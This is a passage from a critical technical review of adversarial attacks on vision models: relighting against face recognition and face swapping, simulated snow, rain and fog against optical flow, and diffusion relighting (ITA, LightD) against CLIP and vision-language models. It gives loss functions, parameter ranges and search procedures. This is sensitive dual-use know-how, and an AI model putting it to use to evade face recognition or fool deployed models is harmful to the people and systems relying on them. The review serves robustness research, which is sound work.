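The digital attack lowered FaceNet's similarity score by 0.40, while the bulb lowered it by 0.12, only about 30% as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial light is reproducible. The two pictures may well look alike, but the bulb did not reproduce most of the effect on FaceNet. Whether a similarity of 0.59 would have kept the volunteer from being recognized depends on the system's threshold.

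One volunteer is too few to tell whether 30% is typical. The share could be much larger or smaller for a different face, or for the same face on another day. Zhang and colleagues still claim in the abstract of their 2024 journal version that the adversarial lighting is "reproducible in the real world".

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) groups this experiment with attacks that project patterns onto a face, and describes adjusted lighting as more natural and harder to detect. This is probably true in the photograph but less so at the scene, where someone has to hold a bulb near the person's face at the right moment.

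### What one lamp can reproduce

Part of the loss was probably unavoidable, because a single lamp cannot set nine coefficients independently. For a distant lamp of strength s in direction d, each coefficient is

L = s × (value of that pattern in direction d)

The two angles and strength of a single lamp therefore determine all nine values. If the search result requires extra light from the left and the right but not from the front, one lamp can't produce it.

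In the earlier invented example, the attacker changed only the up-down coefficient, by −0.4. A lamp with a strength of about 0.82 directly below the face can produce that change, but it also raises the uniform coefficient by 0.23 and changes some of the finer ones.

An added lamp also can't darken anything. In the example, the forehead fell from 168 to 120, which would require dimming the original light or shortening the camera's exposure. A shorter exposure would darken the cheek too, but the cheek didn't change.

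The real photograph also contains effects that the formula leaves out. Light from below casts the nose's shadow up the face and puts highlights on oily skin, eyes and glasses. These effects might confuse a recognizer further or restore some useful detail, but the search can't account for them.

Photographs taken with one lamp at a time would avoid much of this problem. *POLAR* (2025) provides a large set of such portraits and the measured direction of each lamp. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of one person's photographs shows that person under any mixture of those lamps, with real shadows and highlights. *3DPR* (2025) relights faces this way and criticizes a rival method for using spherical harmonics, which miss sharp shadows and highlights.

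An attack could search over only non-negative weights for the lamps, so that somebody with the same lamps could reproduce any lighting it found, but the attack would need many photographs of the person.

### Current recognizers in ordinary light

Real lighting can disrupt face recognition even when nobody has searched for a harmful setting. *EventFace* (2026) compared faces photographed in normal indoor light with the same people in dim light or light from one side. In one side-lit example, the similarity score from an ordinary colour camera fell to 0.1635. That is lower than any score in the robot-arm experiment, but the recognizers differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. *EventFace* also proposes a different type of camera for these conditions, and a single example doesn't show how often ordinary cameras fail.

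The effect is much smaller when the lighting is fairly controlled. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) tested a recent ArcFace-type recognizer on police photographs of women. They selected the 1,000 pairs in which two photographs of the same person were closest in brightness. Compared with the full set, the recognizer's average similarity score for these pairs was 4.2% higher for women labelled Caucasian and 1.4% higher for women labelled African American.

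Pangelinan and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that bad exposure can cause two opposite errors. Two photographs of the same person fail to match more often when their exposures differ greatly, and photographs of two different people match by mistake more often when both are overexposed or both are underexposed. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether light could make a person unrecognizable, not whether it could make them pass as someone else.

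*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024) turns these errors into a test called Eclipse, with 6,000 pairs of badly exposed photographs. The paper uses a recognition model to choose the hardest pairs, so Eclipse is a kind of search for the worst light among real photographs. Such a search can't find an impossible light or exploit a flaw in a generator. But it is limited to the light the photographers happened to use, and it sorts faces by brightness, not by the light's direction.

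Eclipse is still in use, for example in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025). The *OODFace* benchmark covers 19 recognition models and three commercial services, but its lighting tests also leave out the direction of the light. They change the brightness, contrast or saturation of the whole image, which is more like adjusting a camera setting than lighting a face from below.

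### Relighting joined to noise

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide people's identities, lists the relighting attack as a privacy tool. Someone who edits a photograph before posting it changes the lighting digitally, so the result only has to look acceptable, even if the lighting is physically impossible.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses relighting in this way to protect photographs against face swapping, in which a model puts one person's face onto a picture of someone else. The model first extracts the person's identity from the source photograph. The paper's method, AIR, alters that photograph so that the model extracts the wrong identity and the swapped face no longer resembles the person. A 2025 conference accepted the paper before it was posted in June 2026.

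AIR relights the face with DPR and then adds faint noise. It chooses the light V and the noise δ together to minimize

Σ cos( φᵢ(x), φᵢ(relit x + δ) ) + β · Σ pⱼ

The first sum runs over eight face recognition networks. Attacking several at once makes the result more likely to transfer to the face-swapping model, which the method never uses. The noise can change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

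The second sum discourages unusual light. AIR fixes the first two coefficients at 1 and 0, and each of the other seven incurs a penalty if it leaves its normal range:

pⱼ = 1 − exp( −½ · ((Vⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² )

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the coefficient's mean and standard deviation in DPR's training data. The penalty is a softer limit than the budget ε, because a coefficient can leave its range if that helps the attack enough. The penalty is 0.86 at two standard deviations from the mean and never exceeds 1.

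In the main experiments β is 1, so the seven penalties total less than 7, while lowering the eight similarities from 1 to 0 improves the objective by 8. The search can therefore produce very unusual lighting. With β = 10, the penalty for a single coefficient two standard deviations from the mean exceeds 8.

Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the closest match to the swapped picture, among 1,000 people, is no longer the owner of the face. The table gives the success rate of each part of AIR.

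| Face-swapping model | No attack | Noise alone | Relighting alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 21.1% | 52.3% | 69.9% |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 36.6% | 49.6% | 81.1% |
| Diffface | 0.9% | 46.2% | 50.8% | 90.2% |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 97.0% |

Relighting with seven adjustable parameters was more effective than noise with hundreds of thousands on four of the five models, and combining the two was most effective on all five. DiffSwap is a special case because it lost the person's identity in nearly half of the swaps even without an attack.

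The table has no row for random light, so we can't tell from it how much of the relighting effect came from the search. Fixing the first two coefficients may change the light in a photograph before the search begins, and DPR may leave traces of its own. With β = 10, which keeps the light closer to normal, AIR's success on MegaGAN fell from 79.6% to 66.5%. Much of its success therefore doesn't depend on extreme light.

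Lyu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, combining light and noise can produce images that neither could produce alone. This gives the attack more options, but the search may not find the best ones. AIR normally smooths the gradient used for the noise, by an amount that depends on how rough each part of the image is. In their experiments, light and noise together succeeded on MegaGAN only 16.3% of the time without this smoothing, far less often than light alone. The search could have matched light alone by leaving the noise at zero, but it got stuck at a worse solution.

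The robustness results need checking too. After JPEG compression, AIR's reported scores on MegaGAN are identical to its scores without compression on all five measures, while most scores for the rival methods change slightly. Someone may have copied the row by mistake.

In a study of image quality, 72 people looked at each picture for two seconds and rated its flaws from 1 to 5. Of the ratings for AIR's images, 34.5% were a 4 or 5, meaning strong flaws, compared with 7.4% for the originals. The two rival methods did worse, at 61.1% and 74.1%, but they used noise of up to 0.05, so the comparison doesn't show that relighting made AIR's pictures look better. Lyu and colleagues describe AIR's effect on image quality as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with its 34.5% rate of strong flaws.

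## Snow, rain and fog placed in three dimensions to mislead motion estimation

A learned generator may place snow where real snow could not fall. A tester can instead calculate where each falling flake would appear in a picture. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn did this in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) to mislead networks that estimate motion, and added rain, fire sparks and fog in *Distracting Downpour* (2023).

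Motion estimation compares two consecutive frames, which makes it a demanding test for artificial weather. GAN-made snow that changes from frame to frame would look like movement.

### Optical flow and its error

Optical flow is the motion of every pixel between two frames. For each pixel, a network outputs how far it moved horizontally and vertically. If one estimate is (6, 0) and another is (3, 4), they differ by (−3, 4), a distance of 5 pixels. This distance is the endpoint error, and the average endpoint error (AEE) is its mean over the image:

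AEE(f, g) = average over all pixels i of ‖fᵢ − gᵢ‖

In the 2023 paper, f is a network's flow on the clean frames and g is its flow on the snowy ones. Comparing f and g, like DeepRoad's test, measures how much the output changes, not whether it is correct.

The flakes complicate this measure because they move too. Suppose they cover 10% of the image and move 20 pixels relative to the background. A network that tracked every flake perfectly would still score 2 pixels. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that the correct flow for a snowy scene can be calculated, since the motion of each flake is known, but the scores don't use that flow.

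### Drawing one flake in two frames

The method needs the depth of every pixel and the position of the camera. Sintel, a standard dataset made from an animated film, provides both. Schmalfuss and colleagues pick 3,000 random points in the space the camera can see and attach a small picture of a flake to each. They shrink the picture with distance and blur it as an out-of-focus lens would. The flake's place in each frame is

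frame 1: P(p + δ₁)

frame 2: P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

Here p is the flake's starting point in 3D, m is its motion, T accounts for the camera's movement, and P projects a 3D point onto the image. The offsets δ₁ and δ₂ are zero in random snow, and the attack adjusts them.

Nearer objects have to hide the flakes behind them. The visibility of a flake at depth d, in front of or behind a surface at depth D, is

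V = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − D)))

A hard cut-off would give a gradient search no useful gradient, so the search uses a β of 30, which makes the cut-off gradual, while ordinary drawing uses 250. A flake 0.1 units behind a wall is about 5% visible when β is 30 and invisible when it is 250. The method also draws flakes at fractional pixel positions, so that a tiny movement changes the image slightly.

Each rain streak is made of 20 faint copies of one drop, placed along its 3D path. The fog consists of 60 large translucent puffs, not the depth-dependent veil described by the fog formula.

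The geometry is careful, but the default snow and rain only brighten what is behind them, as coloured light would, whereas real flakes are solid. In a test with blurred white particles, those that brightened the background changed the output of one network, FlowNet2, by 14.05 pixels, while solid-looking ones changed it by 10.03.

The benchmark *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) takes a simpler approach. It draws different flakes in each frame, all moving in a consistent direction, so a network cannot follow any single flake from one frame to the next.

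### What the search can change

The attack tries to make the network report that nothing moves. It minimizes

AEE(flow on snowy frames, 0) + (1000/n) · Σ (‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖²)/d

where n is the number of particles and the sum runs over all of them. The second term discourages large offsets, especially for near flakes, where a shift is easier to see. Snow falls 0.2 units per frame. If every flake were 10 units away, moving each starting point by 0.1 would cost 1000 × 0.1²/10 = 1. The search would accept this if it lowered the average predicted motion by more than 1 pixel.

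The search can also change each particle's colour and transparency, with no penalty inside the valid range. It can therefore hide any of the 3,000 flakes by making it fully transparent, without moving it.

In a test with grey particles, changing only their colour and transparency raised the FlowFormer network's score from 2.56 to 5.84. Moving the particles raised it to 5.49, and changing everything at once raised it to 5.71. The combined search should have done at least as well as the colour search, but its learning rate was 100 times smaller, so it probably stopped short of the worst case. The main snow attack used the same small rate.

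### Random and optimized weather

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested six flow networks: three accurate ones (RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer), two less accurate ones (FlowNet2 and SpyNet), and FlowNetCRobust, which was designed to resist attacks. The table shows how much each network's output changed, in pixels, over the full Sintel training set. The last column is for PCFA, an attack that makes small changes to individual pixels.

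| Network | Random snow | Optimized snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

FlowFormer is the most affected by PCFA and the least affected by snow. FlowNet2 resists PCFA fairly well but does worst in optimized snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that accurate networks treat each flake as a small moving object, while less accurate ones spread its motion over the surrounding area.

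The paper presents FlowNet2's weakness to adversarial weather as surprising, but most of that weakness already appears in random snow. FlowNet2's output changes 3.7 times as much as FlowFormer's in random snow, and only 2.4 times as much in optimized snow. Optimizing the snow at least doubles the change in output for the three accurate networks, but increases it by only 41% to 58% for the others.

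The 2022 results also complicate the claim, because an accurate network can evidently lose its advantage in dense snow. The attack's strength is measured by the average length of the predicted motion, with lower numbers meaning a stronger attack. With 1,000 optimized flakes, GMA was the least affected of three networks, at 8.56 pixels. With 5,000, its average fell to 2.29, about the same as FlowNet2's 2.28 and lower than SpyNet's 3.62.

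The results for the other effects are harder to compare because the random scores below cover the full training set, while the optimized ones cover only 115 frame pairs (the first five from each scene).

| Network | Rain: random | Rain: optimized | Sparks: random | Sparks: optimized | Fog: random | Fog: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.86 | 21.95 | 12.57 | 22.76 | 4.72 | 2.32 |
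| FlowNetCRobust | 11.52 | 19.85 | 12.07 | 19.54 | 5.25 | 3.37 |
| SpyNet | 4.64 | 8.37 | 4.21 | 8.25 | 5.87 | 2.28 |
| RAFT | 3.50 | 9.53 | 3.74 | 8.72 | 3.59 | 0.92 |
| GMA | 2.49 | 8.22 | 2.95 | 9.39 | 3.66 | 0.97 |
| FlowFormer | 2.05 | 5.82 | 3.03 | 6.41 | 3.24 | 0.73 |

Optimized fog appears to do less harm than random fog. The smaller set of 115 frame pairs doesn't obviously explain this, because every network's score for optimized snow was slightly higher on that set than on the full one. Without scores for random fog on the same pairs, we can't tell whether optimization made the fog more harmful.

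Fog can also mislead motion estimation. On KITTI, a set of real driving footage, random fog changed SpyNet's output by 11.48 pixels, about twice as much as random snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest that fog hides more in KITTI because the scenes are deeper. *Adverse Weather Optical Flow* (2024), which presents a method for adapting flow networks to bad weather, reports that the method performs poorly in dense fog.

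### Possible flakes, improbable snowfall

The whole arrangement of flakes can be very unlikely even if each flake is roughly where a real one could be. Suppose an attack works only if 100 particular flakes each land in the right half of the space open to them. With random snow, this would happen about once in 10³⁰ tries, so a billion cameras recording 20 frames a second would capture it about once every two trillion years.

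This argument is incomplete, though, because any exact arrangement of snowflakes is improbable. The risk in real weather depends on how many other arrangements would do similar harm. If there are enough of them, an ordinary storm will produce one. A tester could check this by adding thousands of random snowfalls to the same frames and looking at the most harmful ones. Schmalfuss and colleagues report only averages for random snow.

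Random snow does 71% as much harm to FlowNet2 as optimized snow, so optimizing the arrangement adds relatively little. For GMA the figure is 42%, so more than half of the harm depends on the arrangement.

The transfer results in the 2022 paper suggest that these arrangements are quite specialized. SpyNet's average predicted motion was 13.29 pixels in random snow and 4.54 in snow optimized against it. In snow optimized against the other two networks it was 13.80 and 13.44, so the attack did not transfer to it at all. GMA's fell only from 12.25 to between 10 and 11. (FlowNet2's fell from 21.93 to between 14 and 17, but this may even be an improvement, because random snow had probably made it overestimate the motion.)

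The adversarial lights for faces transferred much better, but they had only nine coefficients, whereas the search here adjusts 21,000 numbers, seven for each of 3,000 flakes.

In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with single images. They scattered bright dots over a photograph, stretched them into streaks, and adjusted the dots, streak direction and brightness to fool an image classifier. In one test, ordinary rain covering the same area fooled the target classifier 45.5% of the time, and optimized rain fooled it 98.6% of the time. The same optimized rain fooled three other classifiers only 9 to 19 percentage points more often than ordinary rain did.

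The clearest evidence comes from *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which adds haze to photographs using the fog formula and depths estimated from the image. One version of the attack searches for a single haze density and brightness to apply to the whole image. It fooled four classifiers only 3% to 9% of the time on ImageNet photographs. When both values could vary smoothly across the image, the success rate rose to between 96% and almost 100%.

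Both versions start from the same haze and take ten steps of the same size. The haze at any one point in the successful images is therefore not unusual, and the attack works because of how the thick and thin patches are arranged. Real haze can be uneven, but nothing makes it form the pattern that confuses a particular classifier.

### What a tester can learn from an unlikely storm

Schmalfuss and colleagues concede that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible", and describe the attack as a worst-case test rather than a threat. If scattered white dots can make an optical flow network estimate no motion in a moving scene, the network has a weakness, even if those dots are unlikely to occur.

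Their retraining experiment gives this reply some support, because it showed that the weakness was real and that training could largely remove it. They added random snow to half of RAFT's training frames from one version of Sintel, and after retraining, its score under optimized snow fell from 9.93 to 3.76. Its score under optimized rain fell from 8.02 to 5.96, although the training included no rain, and its accuracy on clean images improved slightly.

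But random snow was enough to fix it, much as random weather usually was in experiments by Robey, Hassani and Pappas. Schmalfuss and colleagues did not train a network on optimized snow, so their results don't show whether optimizing the snow would have helped.

Zhai and colleagues tried to recreate their simulated rain outdoors, using a watering can to match the amount of rain and an electric fan to match its direction. The photograph fooled an object detector, as the digital version had. A watering can and a fan can't place individual streaks, so the experiment reproduced heavy, slanting rain but not the arrangement of streaks that the search had found. They did not compare the result with an ordinary spray of water, which might also have fooled the detector. Zhai and colleagues reply that they meant only to show that rain that defeats a network can be simulated, not to control natural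 rain.

Light is much easier to place. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) project patterns onto an object to mislead a network that estimates depth from one image. They test each candidate pattern in the real scene, so they only select patterns the projector can produce. In their experiments, parts of objects disappeared from the estimated scene.

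### Weather painted on the lens

An attacker can create an unlikely arrangement of rain or snow without searching for one. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) paints patterns over images to imitate rain, snow or hail on a camera lens. The attacker needs to know only the image size and applies the same pattern to every image.

The images come from CIFAR-10 and measure 32 × 32 pixels. The snow consists of single bright pixels in evenly spaced rows, covering roughly 15% of the image. Relative to image width, each dot is as wide as 60 pixels in a 1,920-pixel-wide video frame. Real snow on a lens is unlikely to form such large dots in a regular grid.

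The reported success rates range from 30% to 82.5%, but they count every misclassified image, including those the network would have got wrong anyway. The 30% result is for snow on CapsNet, a network that already misclassified about 20% of clean test images. The other effects are larger. For example, hail raised ResNet's error from about 8% to 78.5%. It's unclear whether resemblance to weather contributes to these errors, because there is no comparison with other patterns of the same size and brightness.

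### Random weather for two cameras

Schmalfuss and colleagues suggested extending their attack to depth and stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) extended the snow and rain to stereo but did not extend the search. It also made the particles look solid, improved their lighting, and replaced the fog puffs with a standard fog formula.

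Snow and rain were still among the most harmful of the 20 effects they tested on flow networks. Snow changed FlowNet2's output by 39.79 pixels and RAFT's by 7.16, while a change in brightness moved both by less than 1 pixel. (These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the scenes are different and have a higher resolution.)

Oei and colleagues again found that the errors of accurate networks tend to stay close to the particles, but accuracy was only weakly linked to robustness. Snow changed the output of SEA-RAFT, the most accurate of the nine flow networks on clean images, by 8.54 pixels, more than it changed RAFT's.

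## Diffusion relighting against vision-language models

The snow attack needed the depth of every pixel and the position of the camera, which few photographs include. A relighting model needs only the photograph and some indication of the new lighting. Researchers have recently used relighting models to attack vision-language models, which connect images with text and can name the objects in a photograph, describe the scene or answer questions about it.

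### An earlier attack with one brightness curve

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) fooled ordinary image classifiers by changing the lightness of a whole photograph, without using a relighting model. Their Adversarial Lightness Attack (*ALA*) separates each pixel's lightness from its colour and passes the lightness through a curve made of 64 straight pieces. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the slope of each piece.

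Photo editors normally keep such a curve rising, so that the lighter of two pixels stays lighter. With that rule, the basic attack fooled ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on 84% of ImageNet photographs. Letting the curve fall as well as rise raised the rate to 94%, and the finished version reached 97.5%.

In an invented example with four pieces, the curve rises from 0 to 0.5 over the darkest quarter of the scale, falls to 0.25 over the next quarter and then climbs to 1. A pixel of lightness 0.25 becomes 0.5 and a pixel of lightness 0.5 becomes 0.25, so a dark cat on a pale sofa turns into a pale cat on a dark sofa. A spotlight on the cat could do something similar, but the curve makes the same change to every pixel of a given lightness, wherever it is in the room and whichever way its surface faces. ALA is therefore closer to photo editing than to relighting.

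Huang and colleagues still tried to reproduce the attack with real lights. They photographed 50 objects, ran a simpler version of the attack with 16 pieces, and then rearranged the lighting until each scene resembled the attacked picture. The new photographs fooled ResNet50 80% of the time. This looks much better than the robot-arm test, where most of the digital attack's effect was lost with a real bulb. However, they report no photographs of the same objects in other unusual light, which might have fooled ResNet50 nearly as often.

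### From three spots to a relit photograph

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, introduced the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which searches for three spots of light that make a vision-language model misname an object. (This is a different group from the ones that built UNIT and the renderer for adversarial light.)

The direct target is CLIP, a family of models that use separate encoders to embed images and text in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's embedding with the embedding of each label in a list, such as "dog" and "couch", and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on that list.

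ITA describes each light with four numbers: a position (x, y) in the image, an intensity I and a radius r. The brightness at a point z is the sum of the three spots:

F(z) = Σ Iᵢ · exp( −‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / (2rᵢ²) )

The intensity can range from 0.5 to 1, and the radius from 10 to 50 pixels. A spot with an intensity of 0.8 and a radius of 40 pixels has a brightness of 0.49 at 40 pixels from its centre, 0.11 at 80 pixels and less than 0.01 at 120. Three such spots leave most of an ordinary photograph's light map close to black.

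The photograph and the light map then go to IC-Light, a diffusion model for relighting that Zhang, Rao and Agrawala presented in 2025. IC-Light encodes both and generates a new version of the photograph in the requested light. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same model for their attack in *Light as Deception*. They explain that IC-Light's training relies on the way light adds up. A picture of a room with two lamps on should match the sum of two pictures, each with a different one of the lamps on.

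This rule encourages believable shading but doesn't preserve shapes. A model could redraw a dog's ear in the same wrong way under every light and still satisfy the rule.

ITA scores each relit image with three terms. The main one is

−log(probability that CLIP assigns to the correct label)

which rises as CLIP loses confidence in the right answer. The second is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the features that another network extracts from them. It is meant to prevent over- and underexposure. The third stops the lights from merging into one, by adding a penalty of

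max(0, 50 − distance between the two lights)

for each pair. The second and third terms have weights of 0.1 and 0.01.

Liu and colleagues add all three terms, and according to the supplement to *When Lighting Deceives*, the search maximizes the total. Taken literally, this would reward pictures that look unlike the original and lights placed on top of each other, the opposite of what the text describes. The plus signs are probably a misprint, but they leave some doubt about how strongly the code restrained the search.

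### Searching with a cloud of settings

The search adjusts 12 numbers, four for each of three lights, using CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Unlike TACTIC's simpler evolutionary search, CMA-ES keeps a normal distribution over all 12 numbers.

Each round draws 20 settings from the cloud. IC-Light renders them, and CLIP's similarities determine their scores. The search then moves the centre of the cloud towards the best settings and reshapes it to favour the directions that worked. If bright lights do harm only when they are also small, most new draws will combine high intensity with a small radius after a few rounds, even though nobody specified that connection in advance.

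A squashing function keeps each number within its range. For intensity, it is

I = 0.75 + 0.25 · tanh(q)

The search can choose any q, but I always stays between 0.5 and 1.

With 200 rounds, the search can examine 4,000 relit versions of each photograph. According to the supplement, this takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 0.6 seconds per version. All 300 test photographs therefore took about 200 processor hours.

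Liu and colleagues chose a gradient-free search because they consider IC-Light non-differentiable. Yang and colleagues do pass gradients through it, however, so the obstacle to using gradients may be the amount of computation required. A gradient-free search also lets an attacker work from CLIP's similarity scores alone, without access to its weights.

### How much harm comes without the search

The test images were ten clear photographs from each of 30 categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. CLIP had to choose among 80 labels. Liu and colleagues compared ITA with two older attacks, mostly known from work on traffic signs. The shadow attack darkens a patch of the image, and the natural light attack adds a patch of light that resembles sunlight.

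The table shows the percentage of photographs that four versions of CLIP labelled correctly.

| Photographs | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Natural light attack | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Shadow attack | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| ITA, random lights | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| ITA, optimized lights | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |

ITA cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by 51 points, and random lights alone cut it by 26. Random lights also accounted for about half of the drop on Meta-CLIP, a little over a third on EVA-CLIP and 62% on OpenAI's CLIP. They did more harm than the shadow attack on all four models, even though the shadow attack includes a search, but the difference on Meta-CLIP was only one point. Much of ITA's advantage over older attacks therefore comes from relighting the whole picture with a diffusion model.

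Optimizing the lights also clearly strengthens the attack. OpenCLIP's accuracy differs by 25 points between random and optimized lights, much more than the uncertainty of about 6 points either way for an accuracy near 50% on 300 photographs. But the random baseline appears to use a single draw per photograph, while the search gets thousands of tries. In TACTIC's night test, repeated random tries came fairly close to evolutionary search for errors over 10 degrees. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the worst of 4,000 random lights.

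EVA-CLIP still labelled 84% of the photographs correctly after a full search on each one. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with more parameters may be slightly more robust, and EVA-CLIP is the largest of the four. But OpenAI's CLIP has a larger image encoder than OpenCLIP and lost just as much accuracy under random lights, so size can't be the only factor. The four models were also trained on different data.

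### Do the pictures look natural?

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o to rate the pictures on a four-point scale. The ratings covered how natural the light looked, whether it was physically consistent, and how likely the picture was to be an attack. The original photographs scored 3.65. Pictures with lights optimized against OpenCLIP scored 2.11, the same as the shadow attack and below the natural light attack, which scored 2.32.

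ITA scored slightly higher against the other three models, from 2.15 to 2.17. That was 0.14 to 0.37 above the shadow attack and about level with the natural light attack. The abstract's claim of "competitive naturalness" is therefore reasonable if it means competitive with older attacks. But Liu and colleagues also say that ITA maintains a high naturalness score against OpenCLIP, and a score of 2.11 doesn't support that. They didn't have people rate the images.

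Random lights alone lowered the OpenCLIP score to 2.56, which accounts for about 70% of the total drop. Most of the unnatural appearance therefore comes from IC-Light and the three-spot light map rather than from the search.

### What is physical about the spots

Liu and colleagues base ITA on the rendering equation, which calculates the light leaving a surface from the light arriving at it. ITA uses only one property of that equation, that contributions from separate lights add. Its spots of light are patches on the photograph and have no position in the scene.

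Suppose a cat sits three metres in front of a wall, and a spot of light falls on the boundary between them in the image. The light map gives both the same brightness. A real lamp half a metre from the cat and 3.5 metres from the wall would light the wall only about a fiftieth as strongly, because brightness falls with the square of the distance. The light map also ignores which way each surface faces.

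IC-Light may correct some of this, since it has learned how light usually falls on objects. But then the 12 numbers no longer determine the light by themselves. A tester can't read a lamp's position from them or look up how often that lighting occurs, as they could with the angle of the sun or the density of fog.

A more serious problem is that IC-Light redraws the object as well as changing the lighting. LPIPS discourages large changes to the image, but it doesn't distinguish a shadow on a dog's face from a change to the face itself. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a reconstruction baseline, so OpenCLIP's 26-point drop under random lights could come from the lighting, the redrawing or both.

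IC-Light has no obvious setting for keeping the original lighting, but a tester could give it an even, neutral light map instead. If OpenCLIP lost 20 points on those pictures, the random spots would explain only about six points of the 26-point drop. Photographs of a few real scenes lit by three movable lamps would be a better check.

Validity is also uncertain. COCO photographs often contain several objects, and a spot could light the couch while leaving the dog beside it in the dark. The test would then count "couch" as an error, even though it fairly describes the picture. Since GPT-4o was already given the pictures, Liu and colleagues could have used it to name the object in each one, both as a rough check on validity and as a test of a stronger model.

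### Captions and answers

Liu and colleagues also tested the pictures on models that generate text. They gave each model pictures already optimized against the type of CLIP encoder it uses to process images, either OpenAI's CLIP or EVA-CLIP. This is only a partial transfer attack, because the search had targeted much the same encoder.

GPT-4 judged how well each caption matched the photograph and whether each answer was correct. All the scores below are percentages.

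| Model | Captions: original | Captions: random | Captions: optimized | Answers: original | Answers: random | Answers: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 (CLIP encoder) | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP encoder) | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
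| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

On average, optimized lights lowered the caption score by 14 points and the answer score by 23. Random lights accounted for a little under half of each drop, but this share varied a lot between models. On the answer score, random lights accounted for 14 of the 21 points LLaVA-1.6 lost, but only 5 of the 26 points OpenFlamingo lost.

Answers may have worsened more than captions because a question often depends on one detail, such as the number of animals, while a caption can get partial credit for describing the rest of the scene. Because the gap between the two tasks is wide, a single figure for ITA's "drop in performance" would be misleading.

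### Light that ChatGPT proposes

In their LightD attack, Yang and colleagues give IC-Light a light map that blends smoothly from one colour to another in a chosen direction. They avoid IC-Light's usual text prompts and background pictures because these can change the contents of the photograph, especially its background.

ChatGPT picks the two colours and the direction from fixed lists, based on the photograph. Yang and colleagues say that this makes the light fit the scene. But they instruct ChatGPT to choose colours that make objects hard to distinguish, suggest black as an option and write that the light should "effectively obscure the details". A model that follows these instructions may well propose a light in which people can't recognize the objects either.

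The attack then has two stages. The first uses the target's gradients, passed back through IC-Light, to adjust the two colours and each one's share of the blend. The second changes the pixels of the light map directly instead. Both use a loss that rewards wrong text while keeping the picture close to the original in CLIP's embedding space.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. They tested BLIP-2 on 1,000 COCO photographs and scored its captions with CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with human-written captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases.

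| What the attack changed | Caption score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.330 |
| Colours of the light | 1.136 |
| Pixels of the light map | 0.868 |
| Both, from random colours | 0.829 |
| Both, from ChatGPT's colours | 0.811 |

Using ChatGPT to choose the colours made almost no difference to the strength of the attack. Yang and colleagues argue that these colours look better, but their evidence is a few example pictures and a small improvement in an automatic quality score.

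Changing the pixels of the light map did more than twice as much harm as changing its colours. The pixel stage can turn the smooth blend into almost any pattern, since nothing in the update formula keeps it smooth. AdvHaze likewise rarely fooled classifiers until the haze could vary across the image. LightD's strongest images may therefore work more because of a fine pattern passed through IC-Light than because of any lighting a person could set up.

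Even the 0.19-point drop from the colours may not all be due to the search, because Yang and colleagues report no scores for pictures that IC-Light relit without optimization. A much simpler, older attack that shifts the photograph's colours came close to LightD, lowering BLIP-2's score to 0.835 compared with LightD's 0.811. ALA lowered it only to 1.178.

Yang and colleagues measure naturalness with NIQE, an automatic score on which lower is better. LightD's pictures for BLIP-2 scored 8.35, better than the 9.52 of the untouched photographs, so NIQE can't be good evidence that their light is believable. For BLIP on the same dataset, the score got worse, rising from 5.79 for the untouched photographs to 9.78 for LightD's pictures.

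### A triangle from a torch

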